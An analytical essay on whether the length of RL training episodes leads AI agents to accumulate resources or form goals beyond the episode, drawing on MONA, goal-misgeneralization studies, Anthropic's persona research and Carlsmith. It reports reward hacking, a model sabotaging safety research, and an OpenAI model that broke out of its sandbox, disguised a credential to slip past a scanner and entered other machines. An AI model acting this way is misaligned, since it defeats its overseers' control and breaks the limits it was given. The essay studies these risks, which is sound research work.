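Dota 2 is a poor test of whether agents come to value something useful for its own sake, because OpenAI rewarded gold directly. A hero received 0.006 points for each unit of gold it gained and kept those points after spending the gold. At that rate, 1,000 gold earned 6 points, more than the 5 points for winning, before adjustments for game time and for sharing rewards within the team. OpenAI also used hand-written rules to choose which items to buy, so the agents had little opportunity to choose between spending and saving.

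In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded agents only for winning or losing and set the horizon to an hour. Any interest in gold would then have come from its usefulness for winning. The agents learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, but the researchers described the agents' skill and fighting, not how much gold they collected.

A long training horizon also doesn't mean that an agent plans equally far ahead. An agent can learn that gathering gold is useful without anticipating the fight ten minutes later in which the gold will help. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict coming events from OpenAI Five's internal state, and found signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agents carried them out. Their method gave little weight to events more than a few minutes away, so it might have missed longer plans.

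### Shortening the horizon on purpose

If longer horizons reinforce longer strategies, shorter horizons should remove some of them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind. Its senior author was Rohin Shah, who raised the objection from episode boundaries. The method counts only the reward for the current step, as if γ were 0. This reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so the agent can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

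The researchers wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, scoring well in a way the designers didn't want. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which made writing the program trivial. In the second, a model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary. With ordinary training, it learned to covertly pass on information about the applicant's nationality. Models trained with the short-sighted method did neither. They scored lower on the reward used in training, but their programs were better when the researchers tested them more thoroughly.

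The third setting is the most useful here because the researchers varied the horizon. An agent in a small grid world earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode as soon as it sees a box go in. The agent can get both boxes into the hole and earn two points if it first uses one box to block the camera's view. Blocking the camera is an investment, like buying the tool, because it takes a few steps and the benefit comes later. Only agents with longer horizons learned to do it. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, agents with the shortest horizons could fail the task altogether, but agents with some intermediate horizon still did the task well without blocking the camera.

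The method reduces performance because an agent trained this way won't discover excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and didn't recommend it for them. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. When the researchers based the overseer's approval on how a decision turned out, the covert use of nationality came back.

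The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about tasks that last for days. But all three settings support the narrower claim that agents don't learn some multi-step strategies from training that gives them no credit for the later benefits. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't remove tendencies a model already had.

### The missing experiment

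No published experiment seems to vary episode length, discounting or resets and then measure whether the trained agents hoard resources in a new setting. Existing work on how the horizon affects power-seeking is theoretical. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for instance, analyses POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of an agent's options. In a simple class of worlds, when the discount factor γ is 0, the most power-seeking action leads to the state with the most possible next steps. When γ is 1, no action seeks more power than staying put, because a perfectly patient agent loses nothing by waiting.

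The same action can therefore count as power-seeking at one horizon and not at another. An experiment that compares horizons needs a measure that counts an action the same way at each one, such as the number of coins an agent collects beyond what it could ever spend.

The experiment would also have to separate the length of an episode from whether saving pays within it. The tool that adds 0.5 per step could do this. It returns 14.5 over 30 steps and 149.5 over 300, so researchers could train four groups of agents with these prices:

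| | Tool returns about three times its price | Tool returns about three-quarters of its price |
|---|---|---|
| 30-step episodes | Price 5 | Price 20 |
| 300-step episodes | Price 50 | Price 200 |

All four groups would start with the same weights. After training, the researchers would freeze the weights and move the agents to a new world with an unfamiliar resource, such as seashells, of which only the first ten can be exchanged for reward. They would count how many shells each agent collected beyond the tenth and how much reward it gave up to get them.

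The agents would have to know about the limit, or collecting extra shells might be a sensible precaution. This favours using language models, which can read the rule in their instructions. Each group would also need a test in which collecting shells was plainly useful. Otherwise an agent that was bad at finding shells, like the ones that got stuck in corners, might look free of greed.

If both groups train for the same total number of steps, agents in 30-step episodes restart ten times as often as agents in the long episodes, so they have many more chances to learn that buying the tool is worthwhile. Short episodes could therefore reinforce accumulation more often than long ones. The researchers would also need to compare the groups after both had bought the tool equally often.

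If agents that benefited from the tool later hoarded shells after both short and long episodes, short episodes would help prevent hoarding only when they made accumulation not worthwhile. If only the agents from long episodes hoarded, even though the tool was equally worthwhile in the short ones, that would be evidence that episode length itself matters.

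## Can a desire learned in short episodes outlast them?

The main reply to the objection from episode boundaries is that a boundary limits which outcomes can earn reward, but the agent may learn a desire without that limit. This reply still rests on argument, because nobody has run the seashell experiment.

### Ten minutes of gold coins

Carlsmith imagines developers training an agent to get gold coins. Suppose each episode lasts ten minutes. The agent might come to want coins within the ten minutes or coins over all time, just as the agent in the loaf example might want loaves with or without a limit at move twenty. Both desires earn the same reward if the agent doesn't know that other episodes exist, or rarely gets a chance to give up coins now for more later. The tool that yields a net gain within every episode also leaves both possibilities open.

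Later the agent might develop *situational awareness*, an understanding that it is an AI system in training. If it wanted coins over all time, it would then have a reason to score well until training ended, just as a system that already wanted power would.

Carlsmith expects desires that outlast the episode mainly because goals don't have time limits by default. An agent that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that desire can persist after the five minutes are up. Making the agent indifferent to what happens afterwards takes extra work, which developers may not know how to do.

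However, some goals stay within the episode even though they don't refer to time. An agent that wants its answer to be honest may not care what happens once it has answered. Whether a desire for resources stays within the episode probably depends on what the agent wants them for. An agent that wants enough computing time to finish the task has no use for more once the task is done, but one that wants computing time for its own sake will still want it.

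Carlsmith suggests that an agent could also learn a limit measured in simulated steps, or a budget of 100 clicks, and that nobody knows how such a limit would translate into hours and days once the agent works in the real world. He thinks this makes goals that extend past the episode more likely. But an agent that wants to finish within 100 clicks still isn't planning for next year, even if the clicks take a week.

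However, Carlsmith points out that training never directly favours the longer goal, and penalises it whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. If the agent spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it fails the task, and training makes such letters less likely.

This protection depends on how often pursuing the longer-term goal reduces the agent's reward within the episode. Developers can create such conflicts deliberately, for instance by offering the agent a choice between five coins now and fifty after the episode ends, and training it not to wait. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this remedy early in training. Once the agent has situational awareness, though, it may take the five coins to hide what it wants, in which case the test would miss its longer-term goal.

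The longer goal might also appear late. An agent could go through most of its training with only a jumble of habits and impulses that favour coins, then decide what it "really wants" when it begins to reflect on them. Some people have arrived at very long-term goals this way, through moral philosophy. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight, because many capable people never reflect so systematically, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

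In all these cases, the longer goal arises for reasons unrelated to how it affects the agent's attitude to training. Carlsmith's other possible source is training itself, which might lengthen a goal because the longer version scores better. For example, if an agent is curious within each episode and wastes time exploring, training could make it less curious, or it could extend the curiosity into the future, so that the agent works hard now to be free to explore later.

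This route is difficult because each weight update makes only a tiny change, in a direction that immediately raises the score. Slightly longer-lasting curiosity may not raise the score at all, since the agent still couldn't escape training in the extra time. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family soon. It is hard to see how a tiny change to his brain could make him care mainly about the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because people have underestimated what small improvements can achieve before, as with the evolution of the eye. If it did happen, acquisitiveness would be a particular concern, since he expects very resource-hungry goals to motivate this sort of good behaviour most reliably.

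### Corners, coins and keys

Experiments have shown that agents can learn goals other than the ones their training rewarded, although none of these experiments involves time. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. They include the maze experiment that Kokotajlo cites, in which an agent headed for the top-right corner instead of the cheese.

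In another of their games, CoinRun, the agent crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

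Researchers later studied the internals of one of the maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, going to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. It is therefore too simple to say that the network learned to want the corner. A trained agent might similarly hoard in some situations and not in others.

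Unlike a corner, keys can be accumulated. In Langosco and colleagues' third game, Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one for each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In these, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

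Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the human love of money. The keys resemble the tokens that chimpanzees worked for, and the agent's interest in them persisted after they stopped being useful. The agent learned this interest in separate mazes and couldn't carry keys from one to the next. Resets therefore don't prevent an agent from hoarding something that was always useful within the episode.

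But the agent had never seen a spare key before the test, so it had no chance to learn that keys could be worthless. The hoarding also happened within a single episode, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an agent would try to keep keys for the next maze if it could.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built their own versions of these games and varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the substitute. In their Keys and Chests, most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agent collected too many keys unless at least around 10% of the mazes had more keys than chests. In the cheese games, the threshold was also about 10% when the substitute for the cheese was a corner, but only about 1% when it was a dish.

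They also proved that a few corrective examples may not be enough. Suppose the best possible score on any level is 1, and 3% of levels have surplus keys. An agent that scores 0 on those levels and does as well as possible on the rest loses only 0.03 on average. If training tends to stop once the average score is within 0.05 of the best possible, it may never correct the failure.

The proposed remedy is to keep choosing levels with high *regret*, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese then gets more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games even when separating levels were very rare. In practice, developers have to estimate the best possible score from what agents have scored so far. With that estimate, one version of the method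 did worse than standard training on Keys and Chests, because agents rarely did well in mazes with surplus keys.

This remedy can't work for the gold coins if the episodes are perfectly isolated, because no situation then distinguishes wanting coins in this episode from wanting coins over all time. Developers who want an agent to pursue its goals only within an episode may have to let it affect later episodes, or at least make it believe that it can, and then train it not to.

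Otherwise, the outcome depends on which goal the network finds easier to learn. Kokotajlo calls predicting this "more an art than a science (if even that)". A goal without a time limit may be simpler because it has one fewer condition. But a network that has only needed to represent the current maze may not have formed any goal about anything beyond it.

### When value is mistaken for reward

In the key-hoarding experiment, the agent learned the wrong thing from a correct reward. A means can also become an end because the reward function rewards it directly.

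Developers often can't write down what they want, so they show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. They then fit a reward function that predicts the answers. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards that occur in it:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁)

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive situations. If clip A scores higher than clip B by an amount d, the method assumes that people choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

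People also think about what will happen next, however. In 2024 Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy therefore proposed adding a term for the situation in which the clip ends:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

V is the value of that final situation, roughly the reward the person expects to follow from it. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), explains that both r and V can be learned from people's choices.

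A person compares two clips of the coin game. The agent buys no bread in either clip, but it ends the first with three coins and the second with none. The person chooses the first clip 90% of the time, because coins buy loaves. The usual method can explain this preference only by assigning reward to the coins themselves, about 2.2 for all three. The newer method can attribute the 2.2 to the loaves that the person expects later.

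This mistake can make the reward within a bounded episode depend on later consequences. V includes everything the person expects after the clip, which can include benefits that come after the episode ends. If people prefer agents that finish a task with money in hand because money will be useful next month, the fitted reward function may reward the agent for having money today. The effect would be the same as when an evaluator approves of buying servers for next year, except that nobody need have intended it.

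In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how much harm this does. They prove that if people compare only single steps from the same starting point, the usual method learns the value function V, up to a constant, with enough data. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

Even a little value in the mixture can be harmful. In one example, an agent starts in a waiting area, where it earns 0 per step. It then moves to a middle state with a reward of −1, where it can stay for any number of steps, then to a goal with a large reward, and then back to the waiting area. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. If the agent spends only one step in the middle state, a full round takes about 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step.

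Suppose the fitted reward function gives the middle state 5 points instead of −1, because people like to see the agent there. Under this function, going round earns about 1.05 points per step, while staying in the middle earns 5. The agent therefore stays in the middle forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a mixture of reward and value causes this once value makes up slightly more than 2% of it.

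The example assumes an endless life, in which the agent can always put off the goal a little longer. A boundary would make the result less severe. An agent that reached the middle state and knew it had 50 steps left would stay for 49 of them and move to the goal on the last. Its true reward would be 51, well below what it could have earned but far from the worst case.

Marklund and colleagues describe a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment, an agent trained on a reward function fitted to people's choices climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward function gives it credit whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion, so it keeps prompting short successes without curing anyone.

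Their theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example, and they expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less neatly. The problem also matters less for coding tasks scored by automatic tests than for tasks where people, or AI systems imitating them, judge whether an agent has left things in a good state.

### People who accumulate past any use

If people gathered things only as means, they would stop when more became useless. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues tested this in *Overearning* (2013). Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise, like someone sawing wood. After enough presses, they earned a chocolate. In a second phase, they could eat what they had earned. The researchers had told them beforehand that they couldn't take any leftovers away, so in effect the session ended in a reset.

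Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that participants who needed 20 presses per chocolate earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3, while those who needed 120 earned 2.5. When the researchers described the study to other people and asked how many chocolates they would want, the best number was about 4, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. The high earners therefore put up with more than twice as much noise as they needed to.

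They don't seem to have enjoyed the work. In a similar study, the researchers told some participants, once they had earned 12 chocolates, that they couldn't earn any more but could still press the button. These participants pressed less than the others and reported being happier.

Hsee and colleagues call the behaviour "mindless accumulation", because people kept working until they were tired instead of stopping when they had enough. In another version, participants earned jokes and had three minutes to read them all. The ideal number of jokes averaged 6.6, but participants earned an average of 11.3. Those who were first asked how many they wanted earned only 6.9. A desire for jokes for their own sake would probably have persisted after that question, so the extra earning looks more like a habit.

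Participants may have learned the habit in daily life, where leftovers usually keep their value. The researchers also speculate that it dates from times when people gathered to survive and could hardly gather too much. Either way, participants carried it into a session where they knew that saving was pointless. For AI, the comparison could be reassuring, because an agent trained only in sessions that reset might carry the opposite habit into a world without resets and save too little.

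Many old people also keep money that they seem unlikely to spend. *The role of health shocks after age 70 on housing and wealth profiles* notes that retirees' assets fall slowly if at all, and that many die with considerable wealth. Retired couples even tend to grow richer, according to De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021) in *Why Do People Save During Retirement?* Standard economic theory predicts instead that people will use up their savings in retirement.

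Medical bills are one good practical reason for this. De Nardi, French and Jones (2009), in *Why do the Elderly Save?*, fitted a model to data on single retired Americans. Among the fifth with the highest incomes, median assets fell from $170,000 at age 74 to $130,000 at 84. Without the medical bills that people pay themselves, the model predicted a fall to $60,000. These bills rise steeply with age and income. A 95-year-old in the top fifth could expect to pay $15,800 a year, compared with $1,700 in the bottom fifth.

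Part of the apparent thrift is also an illusion, because rich people tend to live longer. A group of survivors therefore looks wealthier as it ages, even if every member is spending down their savings. The researchers calculate that ignoring this effect would hide more than half of the actual decline in assets among the 74-year-olds.

The other main explanation is that people want to leave something to their heirs. In the 2009 model, removing this motive barely changed savings except among the richest. But the sample had few very rich people, and the estimate was imprecise. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, include couples and find that most households save more for medical expenses than for bequests. Richer households and couples, who hold most of the wealth, save more for bequests.

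Saving for medical bills is instrumental, so most of this behaviour doesn't support the idea that people come to want money for its own sake. The bequest explanation is harder to interpret, because the 2009 model defines a bequest motive only as satisfaction from the wealth that remains at death. A retiree who simply liked having money would also leave a large estate, so the two motives are hard to tell apart in the model.

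Bequests also show that people can care about what happens after they die, when no reward can reach them. If a human life counts as one long episode, this desire extends beyond its end. But natural selection favours parents whose children do well, so it may have produced the desire directly. Bequests therefore aren't a clear case of a desire spreading beyond the outcomes that shaped it.

### Desires learned from human text

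A language model might acquire human desires without ever being rewarded for gathering anything. During *pretraining*, its first stage of learning, it predicts text written mostly by people, whose desires formed over lives without regular resets. To predict what a character in a novel will do with an inheritance, or how someone on a forum will feel about losing a promotion, the model has to capture what such people want, and those wants last longer than a short training episode.

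Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how this could affect a finished AI assistant. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many human-like characters, or *personas*. In *post-training*, developers train it further, mostly to be helpful and avoid harm. According to Anthropic, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, roughly within the range of characters the model had already learned. The Assistant is still a human-like persona after this training, but it is more knowledgeable and more polite.

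Anthropic supports this with an experiment in which it trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. On Anthropic's account, the model learned from the training what sort of person the Assistant was, and someone who cheats may well be malicious in other ways. When Anthropic explicitly instructed Claude to cheat, the wider bad behaviour disappeared, since cheating on request is little evidence of a person's character.

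If this account is right, an episode boundary may do little to stop a desire from outlasting the episode. Suppose training rewards an agent for grabbing spare computing time during ten-minute tasks. The model might learn that the Assistant is a grasping person. The short episodes would then have selected a character whose desires are drawn from whole human lives and last much longer than ten minutes. Anthropic's experiment was about cheating, though, and ordinary resource gathering may have a weaker effect, because a careful engineer also reserves computing time before a big job. Openly permitting the agent to take what it needs might weaken the effect further.

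Models can learn greed from human text, but that text also describes monks and devoted nurses and includes thousands of years of complaints about misers. The Assistant is supposed to be a helpful character. Copying people could therefore make a system less acquisitive than reinforcement alone would, depending on which character post-training selects.

Text about AI is another influence. Kokotajlo suggests that future systems may take their goals from science fiction and other stereotypes about powerful machines. He cites a preliminary result in which models trained on documents about reward hacking became more likely to reward hack. If a model learned to want power from stories about robots, that desire would come from human imagination rather than from any person's or model's reinforcement history. Anthropic suggests adding better AI role models to the training data.

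Kokotajlo thinks it is an open question whether later reinforcement learning would remove such goals. This training should weaken an inherited desire for resources where acting on it wastes turns or fails tasks, but it could strengthen the desire where getting a little extra computing time helps. If the training tasks never offer a chance to gain money or influence, there is no greedy behaviour to penalise, so the desire could survive largely unchanged, as the wish for coins over all time could.

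Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that they explain everything. Post-training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any character. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Anthropic expected the trend to continue, which could make later models less like personas. Their behavior would then depend less on second-hand human desires and more on what they had been rewarded for in episodes with resets.

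## Does training on long tasks remove the difference?

If reinforcement learning shapes later models more than human text does, the length of their training episodes matters more too. The tool that takes 20 points to acquire and adds 0.5 per step isn't worth getting in a 30-step episode. In a 200-step episode it returns 99.5 points, even though the reset still removes it at the end. Longer tasks could therefore give AI systems some of the rewards for accumulation that people get over a lifetime.

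The task lengths and run times reported for models don't show how long those episodes are. One widely used measure is the length of task a model can do, which Chen and colleagues describe as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes at a fixed rate, such as half of them. A model may finish in twenty minutes what takes a person a day, so this figure doesn't show how long the model ran. Companies also advertise how long their models run in use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes on its Kimi product site a 48-hour run in which its K3 model designed and verified a chip. But a model that runs for two days may have learned from tasks that lasted two hours, and a weight update can credit an action only with benefits that arrive within the training episode.

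### How long training episodes last

The most detailed public figures come from *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes training Alibaba's Qwen models to write a whole software project from a plain-language description. A mid-sized model's training attempts lasted 1.93 hours on average. Attempts by the flagship, Qwen 3.8, involved about 700,000 tokens each. The model made 16 attempts at every task, and for 61% of the tasks the longest attempt took at least four hours. Many of these attempts ended only because they hit a time limit.

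Other work from 2026 counts turns or actions instead of hours. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents that train on runs of 75 or more tool uses, substantially longer than in earlier work. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush report that their company, Cursor, trains its coding model on tasks that take hundreds of actions. However, episodes can be much shorter than the limit allows. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) set the limit at 1,000 turns, but half of the trained model's episodes ended within 31 turns and 95% within 211.

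Episodes of a few hours are much shorter than the week or month that Shah told 80,000 Hours was the likely maximum. The companies with the strongest models may already train on episodes longer than a few hours, but they don't seem to have published any figures.

Alibaba's mid-sized model made about 24,600 attempts over 48 weight updates. At 1.93 hours per attempt, that adds up to more than five years of practice. But every attempt started in a fresh workspace, so files or access gained in one could not help in the next.

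Training time limits how much longer developers can make the tasks. The flagship's 48 updates took 75 hours, and training on each task had to wait for the slowest of its 16 attempts. If that wait was typically about four hours and training time grew in proportion, the same number of updates would take over four months with week-long attempts and about 19 years with year-long ones. Simulation could shorten the wait for some tasks. A simulated shop can go through a year of sales in an afternoon, and an agent running it could earn reward in December for stock it bought in January.

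### Crediting an early action for a late result

Alibaba gives each attempt a single score. An evaluator runs tests on the finished project, or on whatever exists when time runs out. All the actions that training uses from that attempt share the credit, even those taken four hours before the end.

GRPO, the method that compares attempts at the same task, calculates credit like this:

credit = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

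If two of eight attempts pass, every action in those two gets a credit of about 1.73, and every action in the other six, including the good ones, gets about −0.58. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

As tasks get longer, it becomes more common for every attempt in a group to fail. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of going well and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step ones, and all 16 attempts in a group fail at the longer task about 90% of the time. This is one reason to lengthen episodes in stages, as *Long-MDR* recommends, since models early in training make poor use of long attempts, which take a lot of compute.

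Chen and colleagues find the same difficulty throughout the 1,547 papers they survey. A single final score becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers add rewards along the way. In one earlier comparison on mathematics problems, scoring each step worked significantly better than scoring only the final answer, but it required 800,000 human labels.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, found a source of such rewards that is easier to obtain. They trained small language models on household chores simulated in text. With GRPO, a model completed 77% of chores whose shortest solution took four steps or fewer, but only 54% of those that needed more than seven. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of attempts completed part of a chore but didn't finish it, and these received a reward of zero, the same as attempts that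 achieved nothing.

Their method, BEACON, splits each attempt at milestones that software can detect, such as picking up an object or heating it. An action that leads to a milestone earns extra reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step between the action and the milestone. The method then compares that action only with actions from attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the usual comparison of final scores. Success on the longest chores rose to 93%, and the share of attempts that provided a useful training signal rose from 24% to 82%. These chores are much smaller than Alibaba's projects, so the gains may not carry over.

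Milestone rewards can work against accumulation. Suppose a milestone is worth 1 and every attempt reaches it after twenty steps. The first action receives credit of 0.38, while the average action receives 0.64, so this part of the calculation counts against the first action even if it was useful preparation. The comparison of final scores may or may not offset this.

They can also encourage accumulation directly. Picking up an object is a milestone in these chores, so BEACON rewards the model for doing it, much as OpenAI rewarded its agents for gaining gold in Dota 2.

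### Working past the context window

A long task can produce more text than fits in a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. Software can get around this limit with *context compaction*. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes its work so far, the software deletes most of the earlier record, and the model continues from the summary.

Compaction resembles a reset of the agent's memory, but training can still reward what the agent did before it. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) let the model compact its record into a summary up to three times per attempt, and applied the final reward to the summaries as well as the actions. The model could therefore earn reward for leaving itself useful information. When they kept the working model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate at fixing software bugs ranged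 from 49% to 55.5%. Their method is now part of the training of GLM-5.2, a large open model.

In this method, credit still shrinks with distance from the final reward, even though γ is 1. The software processes each stretch between compactions separately, which makes the final reward seem closer to the early stretches than it was. Li and colleagues correct for this by reducing each stretch's credit according to how much text the model generated after it.

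Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, consider the final score too noisy to show which summaries were good. They compare how the model acts after a summary with how it would have acted with the full record, and reward summaries that change its actions little. This, combined with training the later actions in the same way, raised a small model's success rate by 4.6 percentage points on web research and 4.3 on fixing bugs. The comparison runs only until the next compaction, so a note that becomes useful much later can still be credited only through the final score.

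### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which it identifies as the one that had disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI staff used the model in a limited and monitored way inside the company, it did several things that the company's existing tests had not caught.

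In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the barrier meant to block outside access, and then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on this part.

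In another case, the model found that other systems had already solved its problem and tried to get their private solutions from the software that graded submissions. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the scanner would not detect it. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

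OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember helped keep them aligned for longer. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

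Most of this looks like persistence at a task rather than acquisitiveness. The model left its sandbox to give its results away, and it used the credential to look for an answer. One of the low-severity cases comes closest to greed. After noticing that a resource was missing, the model logged into other machines belonging to the same employee, and tried and failed to enter colleagues' machines, all without a good reason. Even this may have been a clumsy search for the missing resource. OpenAI doesn't describe a model keeping its access after finishing a task or taking far more computing power than it could use, either of which would be much better evidence of acquisitiveness.

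These incidents also do not show that long training episodes were the cause. OpenAI writes that a model's actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but this describes the model in use, and OpenAI does not say how long its training episodes were. Longer runs also lead to more failures even if the model's tendencies stay the same. A model with a 1% chance of doing something unwanted in each hour has about a 2% chance of doing so in two hours and a 63% chance in a hundred.

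The incidents do show a capable model treating access as worth working for. If training rewards this often enough, it could lead to the behavior Kokotajlo describes, in which an agent keeps gathering resources after it has stopped reasoning about why.

### Do longer tasks make models seek power?

One argument for expecting long tasks to remove the difference is that they should teach a model to pay more attention to consequences, and so to seek power. A model gains nothing in pretraining by influencing what comes next, whereas reinforcement learning rewards actions for their results. In a one-step task, only the immediate result counts, but in a task of 500 steps, much of an early action's value lies in what it makes possible later, and gaining access or computing power makes many later actions possible. The effect should be stronger if developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement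 learning and if the tasks require general problem-solving, which the model can apply elsewhere.

Pretraining may partly protect a model's character, because it comes first and seems to shape the model strongly. A helpful character also rarely interferes with solving a mathematics problem. A model might therefore go through a lot of reinforcement learning before its character changes much.

This argument gives a good reason to expect models to seek resources as a means to other goals. It doesn't show how far ahead they will look, or whether they will want resources that are no longer useful. Shah told 80,000 Hours that most convergent instrumental goals are a good idea whatever the final goal, so even a well-aligned system would pursue them.

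Carlsmith considers a system trained on month-long episodes. Training would penalise it for ignoring anything that happened within the month. If it wanted a high score, it would have a reason to help seize control of the scoring process, as long as the attempt succeeded before the month ended. But no weight update would depend on anything that happened after that, so the objection from episode boundaries applies to month-long episodes as much as to five-minute ones.

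He still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A system trained on month-long projects would be used to thinking about distant consequences and better at predicting them, and both could serve a longer-term goal if one developed. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that such a system is more likely to ignore the time limit, though he isn't sure how to justify it. He doubts that a five-minute limit is meaningfully simpler than a one-month limit.

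The earlier example in which an agent can buy any number of cheap tools gives his view some support. The agent should stop buying for the last 11 steps, which are more than a third of a 30-step episode but less than 4% of a 300-step one. Longer episodes therefore give an agent a lot of practice at accumulating and little at stopping. It still has to learn to stop, because an agent that spends all its income on tools until the end earns nothing.

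People can also pursue goals much further off than any they have been rewarded for reaching. A twelve-year-old can work towards becoming a surgeon in twenty years. If AI systems learn to imagine distant outcomes and find them attractive, the length of their plans may depend little on the length of their training episodes. But parents and teachers also praise the child's plan, and the child may have an evolved interest in adult success, so the comparison doesn't show that short-term rewards alone would be enough to produce long-term planning.

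Developers may also deliberately train models to pursue long-term goals. They can't wait a year for each score, so they might reward a model after a short episode if its actions seem to promote long-term profit. Carlsmith uses this case to discuss direct pressure. How far ahead the model is trained to look then depends on how far ahead the evaluators look, not on the length of the episode.

The model might learn to please the evaluators. But if they are perceptive and hard to manipulate, it could score just as well by aiming for the profit itself, like an employee who does good work without thinking about performance reviews. Carlsmith also worries that such judgements are imprecise. Evaluators might see that a strategy will make the company successful in three years but miss that it will cause a lot of harm elsewhere, and so accidentally reinforce the wrong long-term goal. MONA, the short-horizon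 method from Google DeepMind, also rewards an overseer's judgement of future usefulness, so shortening the horizon does not by itself remove this risk.

### Could developers keep horizons short?

Many results that customers want take a long time to produce, so companies have a strong reason to train for them. Some safety training also concerns distant outcomes. Carlsmith points out that a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if it won't go off for ten years, though the training conversation may last only minutes.

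Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that much of the research needed to make AI safe could come from systems without long-term goals. Such systems could write papers, run short experiments and look for bugs, and people and other AI systems could score each piece of work soon afterwards.

A series of short tasks can also add up to a long project. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. They ask an AI system that cares only about the reward for its latest suggestion. If they can recognise a good next step, the system gets the most reward by continuing to suggest good steps. It can help them reach a goal a year away without having that goal itself, and so without a reason to gather power for next year.

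This works only if people can check the suggestions, and some important tasks may be too hard to check. Developers may also be unable to keep a system's goals short-term, or someone may turn a short-term system into a long-term one, which Carlsmith thinks could be fairly easy. He considers these concerns fair, but if the system's main fault is persuading people to reward bad plans, he expects plans that look good and don't work, rather than plans designed for a takeover.

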